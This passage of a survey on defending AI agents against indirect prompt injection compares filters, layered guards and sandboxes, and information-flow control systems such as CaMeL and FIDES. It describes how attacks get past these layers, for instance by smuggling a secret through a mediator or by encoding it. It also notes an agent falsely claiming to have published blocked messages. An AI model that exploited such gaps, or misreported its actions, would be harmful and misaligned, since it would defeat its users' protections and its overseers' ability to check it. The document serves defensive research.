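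NeuroTaint replaces sources one at a time, which can hide their combined effect. Suppose the drill's description and manual both falsely promise a two-year warranty. If either promise is enough to persuade the agent, it will still buy the drill when one is replaced. The test could then clear both sources, even though the seller's claims caused the purchase. Cai and colleagues do plan for the opposite case, where the action needs both sources, and report both sources. Their threat model leaves out attacks through images. The tool also works after the run, so it can explain a bad purchase but not prevent it, and it takes about a quarter of a second per unit of the record.

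### Residual influence as a priced budget

A different kind of budget comes from mechanism design, the study of rules that give people reasons to behave honestly. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) considers advisers, possibly AI agents, who are paid according to a later evaluation of their advice. The advice should influence the decision, but an adviser should not be able to influence its own evaluation.

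Della Penna measures the remaining influence by $\varepsilon$, the most that the direct effect of the adviser's report on the evaluation can change the probability of any evaluation result. If changing the evaluation can change the payment by at most $L$, this influence can reduce the advantage of honest advice by at most $2L\varepsilon$. With payments that vary by up to $100 and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.03, the loss is at most $6. Honesty is still the adviser's best choice if its advantage before this loss exceeds $6 plus whatever the adviser could gain from the decision itself.

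This budget is in units of probability, not bits, and it covers the worst report an adviser could submit rather than an average over small random changes. Della Penna argues that outside testing cannot certify a small $\varepsilon$ when an evaluation has many possible results, so the evaluator must limit the influence by design, for instance through differential privacy. For an evaluation that combines several components, Della Penna bounds the total $\varepsilon$ using the components' own values, provided the components are conditionally independent, and gives a counterexample in which the bound fails without that condition. One seller's description, photo and manual are unlikely to meet such a condition, because the seller can coordinate all three.

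## Do separate filters on each channel add up to a safe agent?

An operator who cannot limit an attacker's influence can still filter every input and count how many attacks get through. How well those counts indicate the whole agent's safety depends partly on whether the filters fail independently of one another, a condition like the one Della Penna's bound needed.

### Three common defences

A detector is a classifier that reads a piece of outside content before the agent does and flags likely injections. One example is PIGuard, which Ma and colleagues got past by revising their attacks. Detectors are easy to add because the agent doesn't have to change. But a detector that reads only the passage can't check it against the user's request. False alarms also accumulate. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of honest passages and its errors are independent, an agent that reads 100 such passages during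 a task has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. Raising the threshold for flagging a passage reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through.

A second defence marks untrusted text. The program around the model puts delimiters around a tool's output, or inserts a special symbol throughout it, and tells the model to treat marked text as data. This restores some of the information about where text came from, which is lost when tool outputs join the user's request in one sequence. But marking works only as far as the model follows the instruction, and in the tests by Wu and colleagues, telling the model to ignore injected instructions did not help.

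Developers can also train the model to rank instructions by source, with the operator's and the user's instructions above anything in a web page or a tool result. OpenAI calls this an instruction hierarchy. Developers train the model on examples where the levels conflict and reward it for obeying the higher one. The training applies to every text channel at once, but it doesn't work equally well on all of them. Sakib and colleagues found that the same model could resist a text in a tool's output but obey the same text in the tool's description.

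All three defences look for instructions, or weaken them. A drill seller who falsely writes "two-year warranty" has given no instruction at all.

### How small miss rates grow

Some invented numbers show how quickly misses add up. Suppose every filter misses 1% of attacks, the drill seller needs to get past only one filter once, and each attempt is independent of the others. With $n$ channels, $k$ attempts on each and a miss rate of $m$, the chance that at least one attack reaches the agent is

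$$1-(1-m)^{nk}$$

| Attempts on each channel | One channel, 1% missed | Four channels, 1% missed | Four channels, 0.1% missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 33% | 3.9% |
| 100 | 63% | 98% | 33% |

Filters that are ten times better only postpone the same result until the attacker has made ten times as many attempts.

The formula can exaggerate how much repeated attempts help an attacker, because real attempts are not independent. In February 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the developer's report on its tests of the model) gave injection success rates by number of attempts. VentureBeat reported that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time against an agent that operates a computer through its graphical interface. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6%. If the attempts had been independent, the attacker would have reached that rate after about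 eight attempts and been almost certain of success well before the 200th. Evidently, attacks succeed early in some test scenarios and keep failing in others.

Even if the filters' failures are related, the chance that any attack gets through is at most the sum of the miss rates, $nkm$. With four channels that each miss 1% of attacks, the chance that at least one attack in a single round gets through is at most 4%. This limit holds only if $m$ is the miss rate for the attacker's best attack, not the average over a test set. It also doesn't cover attacks split between channels so that no single piece counts as an attack.

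An attacker can also target many users at once instead of repeatedly targeting one. If 1,000 shopping agents read the same listing and each has a 1% chance of buying the wrong drill because of it, the seller can expect ten extra sales on average, whether or not the agents' failures are independent.

### When a second filter helps

Stacking filters on the same channel should work in the defender's favour, because an attack then has to get past all of them. For two filters, $A$ and $B$,

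$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(A \text{ misses}) \times P(B \text{ misses} \mid A \text{ missed})$$

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that filters $A$ and $B$ each miss 10 attacks out of 100. If their failures are independent, $B$ catches nine of the ten that $A$ missed, and one gets through. If their failures overlap more, $B$ might miss six of the ten. If both filters miss the same attacks, all ten get through, and the second filter adds only running costs and false alarms. When six get through, an attacker who can test attacks against both filters together will find one of the six and use it repeatedly, so the average over the 100 attacks no longer describes the risk.

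Filters often share blind spots because their makers train them on the same published attacks or build them on similar language models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports on a large public competition in which some attack strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several companies' models. A checker from a different company might therefore fail on the same attack as the agent it checks. The overlap was not complete, since the organisers also published 95 attacks that worked on Alibaba's Qwen but on none of the closed models. Participants could also reuse successful attacks from one model on another, which may have inflated the apparent overlap.

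How much a second layer catches also depends on how long the attacker keeps trying. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's figures, reports that additional safeguards for browser agents reduced successful attacks from 80.4% to 7.4% on Opus 4.6 and from 55.4% to 4.1% on the smaller Sonnet 4.6, a reduction of more than 90% for both models. In the computer-use test, safeguards reduced the rate after 200 attempts only from 78.6% to 57.1%. The two tests differ in more than the number of attempts, so the gap has several possible causes, but the browser results would still be a poor guide to the computer-use test.

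### How many attacks still succeed

Rates have fallen steeply during 2026. The table collects figures that the developers published for agents facing injected content:

| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use, one attempt | 17.8% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Computer use, one attempt | 0.43% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Browser, no extra safeguards | 0.68% (1 of 148) |
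| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Coding, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser | 0% (129 scenarios) |
| Claude Opus 5 | General injection test, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Indirect injection | 2.87% |

The coding figure comes from Digital Applied (2026), which gives 2.09% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports both Opus 5 figures. The general test came from the security firm Gray Swan, and Opus 4.8 had let 5.5% through on it. Robustness improved again in the next models, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on their system card. For OpenAI, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports 99.99% robustness to direct attacks and 97.13% to indirect ones, so the defenses were far weaker on the channels that strangers write to.

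These rates are hard to combine. Anthropic reports a separate rate for each surface, or kind of agent (coding, computer use and browser use), so an agent that does all three has no single published rate. The rows also differ in the number of attempts. If the 2.87% for GPT-6 Sol applied independently to each attempt, an attacker would have an even chance of success within about 24 attempts, but the Opus 4.6 figures show how misleading such an extrapolation can be.

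The zero for Opus 5 is also uncertain. Even if future attacks resembled the tested ones, 129 scenarios without a failure would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 2.3%, at 95% confidence. Attackers can also invent new attacks. The security company PromptArmor presents its benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, as the only known one with successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in that result, but if it is right, the model would have had a perfect score on every other known benchmark. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) makes a similar point about its alignment tests: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

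The public competition provides a larger sample, although its 13 models date mostly from 2025. It had 18 scenarios with tool-using agents, 15 with coding agents and eight with computer-use agents. Over three weeks, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply to the user didn't reveal it. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). More capable models were only slightly more robust, if at all. Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants showed no sign of running out of attacks that worked.

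The organisers call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is in a single turn, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. The drill seller has neither advantage. Most real attackers would therefore achieve lower rates, but the results are not a strict upper bound, since more skilful participants might have done better.

### Attackers who know the defence

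Much of the optimism about individual filters comes from tests with attacks that predate the filter. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025; USENIX Security 2026), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to get past a model's safety training), using attacks adapted to each defence. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. In their original evaluations, most of the 12 had attack success rates near zero.

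Adaptive attacks make the combined miss rate unreliable as well as the individual ones. If an adaptive attacker gets past each of two filters 90% of the time, 81% of attacks would get through both, even if the filters fail independently. Multiplying their published miss rates of 1% would give an estimate of 0.01%.

### Layers tested together

Few researchers have measured defences in combination. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, November 2026) examined a coding agent with two layers of defence. A guard checks every tool call the model proposes, including the destination of any web request. A sandbox, a closed environment for running programs, blocks network access and protects certain files. Because the sandbox also stops legitimate uploads, a third component, the mediator, sends any web request the guard has approved.

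The attacker's text was in project files or a tool result. A run counted as harmful if a dummy secret reached a test server, the agent contacted the unauthorised server, or a protected file changed. Singh and Srinivasa checked the files and the servers' records instead of relying on the defences' logs.

| Defences | Harmful runs, first set | Harmful runs, larger set | Ordinary tasks completed, larger set |
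|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 of 14 | 12 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Guard | 2 of 14 | 6 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Sandbox | 0 of 14 | 0 of 36 | 12 of 24 |
| Guard, sandbox and mediator | 2 of 14 | 4 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| The same with a content check | 0 of 14 | 2 of 36 | 24 of 24 |

The full combination was less secure than the sandbox alone. The guard checked where a request was going but not what it contained, and the mediator then sent the secret past the sandbox to an approved address. The content check, which refuses any request containing a complete line from a file of secrets, stopped the leaks in the first set. However, one attack in the larger set sent the secret without the rest of its line and succeeded both times.

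A layer that can only block cannot let through an attack that the other layers would have stopped. The mediator could let such an attack through because it made an exception to the sandbox's rule. Operators have a strong reason to add such exceptions, since the sandbox alone stopped the agent from completing half of the ordinary tasks. The evaluators in Wu and colleagues' tests had a related flaw, because when they rejected an attempt, the agent got to try again with the same altered page.

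A follow-up used two existing products, SafeAgents as the guard and OpenShell as the sandbox. OpenShell alone allowed no harm in 12 attack runs. Adding SafeAgents without a mediator brought no measurable improvement, with no harm in nine scored runs. With the mediator, two of seven scored runs were harmful. The unscored runs are a serious gap. SafeAgents uses a language model to judge some calls, and in 12 runs the judge failed to return a readable verdict. If every unscored run had been harmful, the mediated total would be seven of 12. A later replay suggested that the limit on the judge's answer length had been too low, because with a higher limit it blocked all 18 calls it was given. The two observed leaks never reached the judge.

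In a separate set of 72 runs, the check for leaked secrets missed three secrets that the agent had encoded before sending. Counting them raised the number of harmful runs with the guard from two in six to four in six. Some attacks never worked even without defences, so their failure against a defended agent is not evidence that the defence works.

Singh and Srinivasa also tried a rule that permits only a fixed list of messages. It stopped both attacks, but also both ordinary uploads, because the agent had written a line break in the wrong form. Once the rule allowed for that, both uploads went through and both attacks still failed. Each of the four times the original rule blocked a message, the agent claimed to have published it, so its own report would have been no use for checking whether the message went out.

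All these experiments used one small local model, attacks that did not adapt, and two repeats of each task. They show how combining layers can undo the protection of the strongest one, but they are far too small to estimate how often that happens.

Zhang, Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Hallucination as Exploit*, tested a combination on many more cases. In their design, the model can propose an action, but a fixed program (the gate) allows it only if separate verifiers support every fact the action depends on, such as the recipient of a message. The verifiers read the page's code, the text recognised in a screenshot, and the accessibility tree (a description of the page made for screen readers).

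Zhang and colleagues compared the gate with a defence that relies on safety instructions in the prompt, using 7,488 recorded tasks, 4,805 of them unsafe. The instructions alone let through 58% of the unsafe actions, and the gate let through none. Requiring approval from both also let through none, but the share of legitimate tasks completed fell from 100% to 95.9%, a loss of about 109 tasks. Adding the instructions could not improve safety in this test, because the gate could not miss an unsafe action under the assumption that the verifiers' evidence was always correct. The result is therefore weak evidence against adding a second layer where verifiers make mistakes.

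When the verifiers had to extract the evidence themselves, using several of them stopped more attacks. In a test with 200 tasks, 40% of the attacks that planted a false belief got past the gate when it used a single verifier. None of the 140 unsafe actions got past when it used all three.

Zhang and colleagues also state that if each pair of verifiers fails independently, and verifier $i$ wrongly accepts a claim with probability $\epsilon_i$, the chance that all of them do is at most the product of the $\epsilon_i$. Two verifiers that each err 5% of the time would then both err at most 0.25% of the time. Pairwise independence is enough for two verifiers but not for three. Suppose one verifier fails when a coin lands heads, a second fails when another coin lands heads, and a third fails when the two coins match. Any two of these failures are independent, but all three occur together a quarter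 of the time, which is twice the bound of one eighth.

Zhang and colleagues' experiments do not show whether real verifiers fail independently. Joint attacks succeeded in none of 300 attempts against two hardened verifiers and in all 100 attempts against two unhardened ones. Both results match the product of the individual failure rates, but they would match it whether or not the failures were independent, because each verifier alone either never failed or always failed. They acknowledge that the product is too optimistic when one attacker controls both sources, as the drill seller does, and conclude that security depends on hardening each channel.

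Asking the same checker repeatedly adds little protection. In one comparison, a GPT-5.4 judge allowed 85.5% of unsafe actions, and a majority vote over five of its answers allowed 87.6%. Voting can't correct a judge that is usually wrong, but if its errors had been independent, the vote would have allowed about 98%. The judge seems to have erred on mostly the same tasks each time.

### The case for layering

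Layers are most useful when they work in different ways. One of Singh and Srinivasa's attacks tried to change a protected file by using another name for it. The guard allowed the change because it checked only the name, but the sandbox checked the file itself and blocked it.

*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea in a proposed operating system for agents. Its four parts verify identities, filter inputs, label memories by origin, and restrict what tools can do on the machine. In the paper's example, an attacker hides an instruction in a comment on a software project to make an agent deploy malicious code. The attacker has to pass as someone entitled to delegate the work, get the comment past the filters, have the agent's summary of it treated as trusted, and stay within the limits on the tools. If the filter misses the comment, the label on the stored summary may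 still show that it came from an untrusted source, and the limits on the tools apply even if the instruction has influenced the model.

Their rule for combining permissions also avoids the mediator's problem. An action needs the approval of every applicable policy, so adding a policy can remove permissions but never grant new ones. The drawback, as with the sandbox, is that each additional policy can also block legitimate work.

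Zou and colleagues claim that the four parts have independent enforcement mechanisms, not that they fail independently. The parts share metadata about where content came from, so a mistake about identity can lead to the wrong trust level, then to the wrong label in memory, and finally to limits that are too loose. Zou and colleagues also claim that each part checks what it receives from the one before, so an early error has to get past several checks. This makes a successful attack harder, but they do not quantify how much harder.

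The drill seller may not have to defeat any of the layers. The listing comes from a real seller, its false warranty claim contains no instruction, the listing is correctly labeled "untrusted", and the agent is allowed to buy a drill. More layers of the same kinds would not change this.

Tests of layered safeguards can support a claim about measured risk, for example that a given set of attacks succeeded 7% of the time with safeguards and 80% without them. An operator could reasonably use such figures to decide how much an agent may spend before it has to ask the user. But the figures don't establish an upper bound on what the seller can achieve. To set one, the operator would need to know how often the later layers miss attacks that get past the earlier ones, for the worst attack anyone could write. The operator can't estimate that rate from a sample of known attacks.

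## What does information-flow control guarantee across all channels?

Information-flow control is based on the idea that if an agent's permissions do not depend on recognising attacks, the operator does not need to know how often filters miss them. Each piece of data carries a label that records how trustworthy and how secret it is. The labels follow the data through every computation, and an ordinary program checks them before each tool call. This check does not depend on the wording of untrusted text, so clever wording cannot get past it.

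### Labels and how they combine

The simplest labels have two parts: data is either trusted or untrusted, and either public or secret. In 1976, the computer scientist Dorothy Denning proposed ordering labels in a lattice, where data may flow only to places with an equal or more restrictive label. Any two labels in a lattice have a join, the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. Suppose the shopping agent combines the user's bank balance, which is trusted and secret, with the drill seller's description, which is untrusted and public:

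$$(\text{trusted}, \text{secret}) \sqcup (\text{untrusted}, \text{public}) = (\text{untrusted}, \text{secret})$$

Combined data therefore gets the lowest trust label and the highest secrecy label among its sources. A summary of an untrusted page is also untrusted, even if it looks harmless.

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) traces the use of labels as permissions to two rules from the 1970s. Bell and LaPadula's rule keeps secret data from anyone not authorised to receive it. Biba's rule is the one that stops injections, because it keeps untrusted data from influencing actions that require trusted inputs. If an operator decides that placing an order requires trusted inputs, Biba's rule forbids every order that depends on untrusted data.

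Labels can also list who may read a piece of data. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of a user, Alex, whose agent reads sales figures in an email from Priya and then an email from Marco. Only Alex and Priya may read the first email, and only Alex and Marco may read the second, so only Alex may read a reply based on both. The agent can't send that reply to Marco on its own, even though nobody has attacked it.

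### Why extra channels do not help the attacker

Suppose the shopping agent reads the description, photo, manual and price-lookup result, all untrusted (U), and then proposes an order. The order's label is the join of these labels with that of the user's trusted request (T):

$$T \sqcup U \sqcup U \sqcup U \sqcup U = U$$

The result would have been the same with one untrusted input or a hundred. Coordinating them makes no difference either, because the join does not depend on their contents. An instruction split between the description and the manual, like those Lee and colleagues tested, gets the same permissions as one kept whole. There is no need to limit how much the seller can change in the untrusted channels, because the rule already covers a seller who replaces everything in them.

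The property behind this is noninterference, which means that changing the untrusted inputs cannot change the trusted outputs. If $t$ is the trusted input and $u_1, \dots, u_n$ are the contents of the untrusted channels, a trusted output $f$ satisfies

$$f(t, u_1, \dots, u_n) = f(t, u'_1, \dots, u'_n)$$

for all possible contents. This joint statement follows from separate statements about each channel, provided that each of them holds whatever the other channels contain. We can replace the contents one channel at a time, and if no single replacement changes the output, all of them together don't either. The certificates for images and sound do not chain in this way, because the first change uses up some of the margin that protects against the second.

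Like PACE's cuts, the strict rule blocks the purchase the user wanted, even if every seller is honest. The guarantee holds for any number of untrusted channels, as long as every one is labelled correctly. If the operator labels the price-lookup service as trusted because it has a good reputation, the seller's own price enters as trusted data.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), which appeared at the machine-learning security conference SaTML in 2026. It develops Simon Willison's "dual-LLM" pattern, in which one model plans without seeing untrusted data and another reads that data without access to tools. CaMeL works in four steps:

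1. A privileged model reads the user's request and nothing from outside. It writes the plan as a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program. When a step has to make sense of outside text, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return a value.
3. Each value carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it.
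4. Before each tool call, a policy written for that tool checks these records.

For the drill, the plan might open the listing, have the quarantined model extract the number of batteries and the length of the warranty, look up the price, and place an order if all three conditions hold. The seller's text can't add a step that sends money elsewhere, because the privileged model finished the plan before the agent opened the listing. The seller still supplies values that the plan tests, so a strict policy on orders would refuse this order.

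*Agent libOS* (2026) sums up the guarantee as keeping untrusted observations from redirecting execution under CaMeL's threat model, which trusts the user's request. Girrens and Wang add that the guarantee depends on every tool's policy being correct and complete, because CaMeL has no single rule that covers all tools.

The fixed plan alone stops many attacks. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) examines the 144 pairs of user task and attack in AgentDojo's banking setting. In 97 of them, the attack needs a tool call or file that a plan for the user's task would never include. But one task tells the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely, and CaMeL's privileged model sometimes wrote a plan with a branch for every tool. With the policy checks off, the file's author could then choose the agent's actions, even though the model wrote the plan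 before the agent read the file.

Policy checks closed that route but blocked much of the useful work. Garby and colleagues ran the 16 banking tasks three times each with GPT-5.2 and MiMo-v2.5. Without the checks, CaMeL completed 32 of 48 runs with GPT-5.2 and 34 with MiMo-v2.5. With the checks, it completed 18 with either model, and no attack succeeded in the runs that finished. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes CaMeL's loss of completed tasks on AgentDojo as comparatively modest, so the loss probably varies with the tasks, the model and the policies.

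CaMeL's tracking has not been proved complete, and Garby and colleagues found gaps in it. Suppose a program sets a public flag to "yes" and changes it to "no" only if some secret condition holds. CaMeL makes the flag secret if it changes. Otherwise the flag stays public, although its value now reveals that the condition was false. Another gap is the loop that retries failed plans, which runs outside the part of CaMeL that tracks labels. An attacker could learn a secret one bit at a time by seeing which attempts the policy blocks. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty to Python, whose flexible features make programs hard to analyse in advance, and recommends a language designed for security.

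### FIDES: one label for everything the planner has read

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, whose planner chooses one action at a time, as in an ordinary agent loop, instead of fixing the plan in advance. A single label records the integrity and secrecy of everything the planner has read so far. Before each tool call, FIDES applies two kinds of policy. A consequential action may go ahead only if the label is trusted, and information may go only to people whom its label allows to read it.

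A single untrusted email would make the planner's whole context untrusted. When a tool result would make the context's label more restrictive, and only then, FIDES stores the result in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. Suppose a user asks the agent to summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague. The planner fetches the emails into one variable, has a quarantined model summarise them into a second, and sends the contents of the second to the colleague. An injection in an email can corrupt the summary, but it can't change the recipient or add another action.

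Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, comparing it with an ordinary planner that reads everything directly. The table shows the percentage of user tasks completed when there was no attack:

| Planner | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policy checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

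Hiding untrusted results recovered part of the drop in completed tasks caused by the checks, except in the travel setting. The travel policies let many tools run in an untrusted context, so the ordinary planner completed just as many tasks with the checks, while GPT-4o often misused FIDES's variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary planner and 21 against FIDES. With checks, Costa and colleagues count no successful attacks against either. AgentDojo's own test had recorded three successes against FIDES, but they excluded these after inspecting them by hand. The cases excluded across all the planners included actions that the policies permitted, so the zero means that no attack broke the policies, though attackers may still have gained something. Costa and colleagues also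 labelled a data field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, but an operator wouldn't have a list of the fields that attackers will use.

The formal guarantee, called explicit secrecy, is that for any particular sequence of tool calls, the effects on public data do not depend on secrets. It does not cover what someone might learn from the sequence itself. If the agent visits a shop's site only when the user's secret budget exceeds $100, the shop could learn something about the budget from the visit, even though the request contains no secret data. The proof also treats the language model as deterministic, meaning the same input always produces the same output.

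Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced FIDES as an experimental feature of the company's Agent Framework. In its worked example, an agent reads public bug reports and can post comments. The comment tool refuses private data but accepts untrusted data, so an injected instruction might still make the agent post something, though not the contents of a private file. If the developer forgets to label a tool, FIDES treats it as trusted and public, which is dangerous if the tool actually returns untrusted or private data.

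### The LLMbda calculus: a proof for every program

CaMeL and FIDES are specific agent designs, whereas the LLMbda calculus is a small programming language for building agents. Garby and colleagues created it and proved a guarantee for every program written in it. A program can send messages to a model, make a temporary copy of a conversation, clear a conversation, and run code that the model has written. Developers can build the dual-LLM pattern with a program that copies the conversation, clears the copy, has the model read the untrusted text there, and then discards the copy.

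Every value and every conversation carries a label. The interpreter also keeps a "program-counter" label, which records which data influenced whether the program reached the current step. If untrusted data determines whether a step runs, the results of that step are untrusted. The interpreter stops a program that tries to change a public conversation because of a secret condition. This closes the kind of gap CaMeL has, where the absence of a change can reveal the secret condition.

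Noninterference needs a more careful definition here. Language models choose words at random, so two runs may differ even on identical inputs, and some runs never produce a result. Take two inputs that differ only in their untrusted parts, and let $\mu(r)$ and $\nu(r)$ be the probabilities of each trusted result $r$. These may add up to less than 1, with the rest being runs that never finish or that the interpreter stops. Garby and colleagues require a single distribution, with a total of at most 1, that is at least as large as both for every result. Such a distribution exists exactly when

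$$\sum_r \max(\mu(r), \nu(r)) \le 1$$

Suppose that with one listing the agent orders the drill 60% of the time and otherwise fails to finish. With another, it orders 30% of the time, declines 40% of the time and fails to finish 30% of the time. The higher ordering rate is 60% and the higher declining rate is 40%. These add up to 100%, so the unfinished runs could explain the whole difference. If the agent declined 50% of the time with the second listing, the sum would be 110%, and the listing must have influenced the decision.

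Garby and colleagues also show that the two sets of probabilities can differ by at most the average share of unfinished runs, which is 35% in the first example. This difference is half the sum of the gaps between the two probabilities of each result. If a program always finishes, the probabilities must be identical, but an attacker who can make many runs fail may still have some effect.

The proof compares each program with a hypothetical version that skips any computation once its label becomes one the observer may not see. That version behaves identically for both inputs because it never uses the parts that differ, and it produces each visible result at least as often as the real program does. Its probabilities therefore provide the single distribution the definition requires.

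This first theorem covers programs that never make exceptions. Useful agents often need an exception called endorsement, which deliberately relabels a piece of untrusted data as trusted. A second theorem, "insulated" noninterference, still holds when programs endorse data and the attacker chooses all the untrusted inputs, but it protects only secrecy. Even if the agent endorsed the drill seller's entire listing, the seller could not use it to extract the user's bank balance. The endorsed listing could still determine which drill the agent buys.

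Garby and colleagues checked the proofs by computer in Lean, and the proofs describe the same interpreter that runs the agents. The theorems place no conditions on how the model behaves, so they hold even if an injection takes over the model completely. They do make the simplifying assumption that all data sources are inside the program. Someone also still has to label those sources correctly and put a check on every sensitive tool.

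Garby and colleagues tested the language in practice by writing an agent called Randori. An agent that retries a failed plan would normally carry untrusted error messages into the next attempt. Randori first tests its plans in an artificial environment whose responses count as trusted, and it uses real data only once a plan works there. The plan can include endorsements, but the model has to choose them before it receives any real data.

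With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 36 of 48 banking runs, twice as many as CaMeL with its checks on. The comparison favours Randori because it enforces only some of CaMeL's policies and is allowed to endorse data. Without endorsement, its completed runs fell from 36 to 30 with Qwen3.7-plus and from 31 to 26 with MiMo-v2.5. Across three models, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs, both on a task where the user had told the agent to pay according to a file whose contents the attacker had replaced. Because there were so few tasks, the completion rates are uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way.

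### Does influence through control flow matter?

Garby and colleagues criticise FIDES for ignoring influence that passes through an agent's decisions rather than its data. They argue that this omission matters most in systems, such as language-model agents, that treat data and instructions interchangeably, because an attacker can then leak secrets efficiently through decisions. They also object that the proof assumes a deterministic model, while deployed models sample words randomly.

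Costa and colleagues explained the first choice in their original paper. They argued that full noninterference would in effect ban any tool call with publicly visible effects once the agent might have read something secret. They also noted that established systems, including web browsers and the Android tracker TaintDroid, provide only the weaker property. This reasoning does not resolve the objection about randomness.

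Randori's results give each side some support. An agent that tracks control flow can complete as many banking tasks as an unprotected one, but some of those tasks required endorsements. The stronger definition therefore still needs exceptions, but it moves them into the program, where a reviewer can find them.

### When labels spread too far

Researchers call the main drawback of these systems label creep. Labels become more restrictive as data is combined, and eventually they block harmless actions. In the FIDES experiments, policy checks cut the share of Slack tasks the ordinary planner completed from 93.3% to 20.0%, with no attacker present. Garby and colleagues cite a similar fall for TypeGuard, which enforces its rules through a programming language's type system. TypeGuard completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks without policies and 8 with them.

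How an agent team is organised affects how far labels spread. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated teams of agents working through interdependent tool calls, without running any language models. It measured the share of calls that introduced a "sensitive" label or ran under one. In teams of five with 20 calls, four of them sensitive, sending all messages through a central agent raised this share by about five percentage points over an ideal layout, and arranging the agents in a ring raised it by three. Direct links avoid the problem because fewer agents handle data they don't need.

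Labels spread less in larger teams, but the number of links to monitor could grow with the square of the team's size. Giving the sensitive tools to a few agents also helped. No layout prevented the loss completely, because some calls depend on sensitive data. The simulation was about secrecy, but untrusted labels spread by the same rule.

Isolated variables, as in FIDES and CaMeL, work well when the agent can pass data along without reading it, but they do not help when the next action depends on the contents. Costa and colleagues found that 5% of AgentDojo's workspace tasks and 44% of its banking tasks have this dependence. The drill purchase does too, because the agent must find out about the warranty before it can decide.

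For such tasks, FIDES lets the planner ask the quarantined model a question whose answer must be yes or no, or one item from a fixed list. A policy can then accept that answer in a consequential action. The shopping agent could ask whether the listing promises two batteries and whether the manual promises two years of warranty. Neither answer can contain an instruction, but the seller can still make either one false. Many restricted answers together can also carry more information, since 20 yes-or-no answers have over a million possible combinations. Costa and colleagues did not use restricted answers in their AgentDojo tests, so the completion rates above do not show how much such answers would help.

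*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) restricts where a value may go as well as its form. Trusted code can release a file path found in an untrusted error log into the "file path" field of one action, but text from the log can't be used to select the tool or mark the action as approved. In 400 test runs with a coding agent, no unauthorised value reached a protected field, and the agent safely completed 231 tasks. Santos-Grueiro does not claim noninterference for the model itself, or that the code validating released values catches every bad one.

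A person can also make the exception. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) distinguishes approving one action from endorsing a piece of data. Endorsing the data keeps the agent's context trusted, so the agent can continue on its own. The paper's agent, PRUDENTIA, has access to its own label and each tool's policy, so it can plan to avoid needless requests to the person. Once it reads one variable without endorsement, its context becomes untrusted, and hiding the other variables has no further benefit.

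Labels can also be more precise. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests labelling text by the website it came from. This would distinguish one shop's text from another's, but not a marketplace's own buttons from a seller's listing on the same site. Another method finds which inputs influenced the model's answer, then generates the answer again from those inputs alone, so the new answer carries only their labels. *Agent libOS* classes this method as one that favours precision and usefulness, in contrast to designs with formal guarantees.

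### Carrying labels into memory

Labels protect an agent with a memory only if they are kept from one request to the next. Suppose the user asks the shopping agent on Monday to find a suitable drill, and on Tuesday to buy "the one we found". If the agent's note from Monday has lost its label, the agent will treat the seller's text in it as its own trusted knowledge.

SPA, the system that Girrens and Wang built for this problem, stores each result's value, label and short description separately. The planner for a later request sees only the description, which gives the result's format, its purpose and the request that produced it. An earlier planner wrote the purpose before any tool ran, so it contains no text from the tools' outputs. A stored value keeps its original label when a plan reuses it.

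For each request, the planner writes one complete plan in a small language with six kinds of step. These steps retrieve a stored value, call a tool, query a quarantined model, display a result, choose between branches or repeat a series of steps. A checker then works through the plan before any of it runs. A step that uses values $x_1, \dots, x_n$ gets the label

$$pc \sqcup \lambda(x_1) \sqcup \dots \sqcup \lambda(x_n)$$

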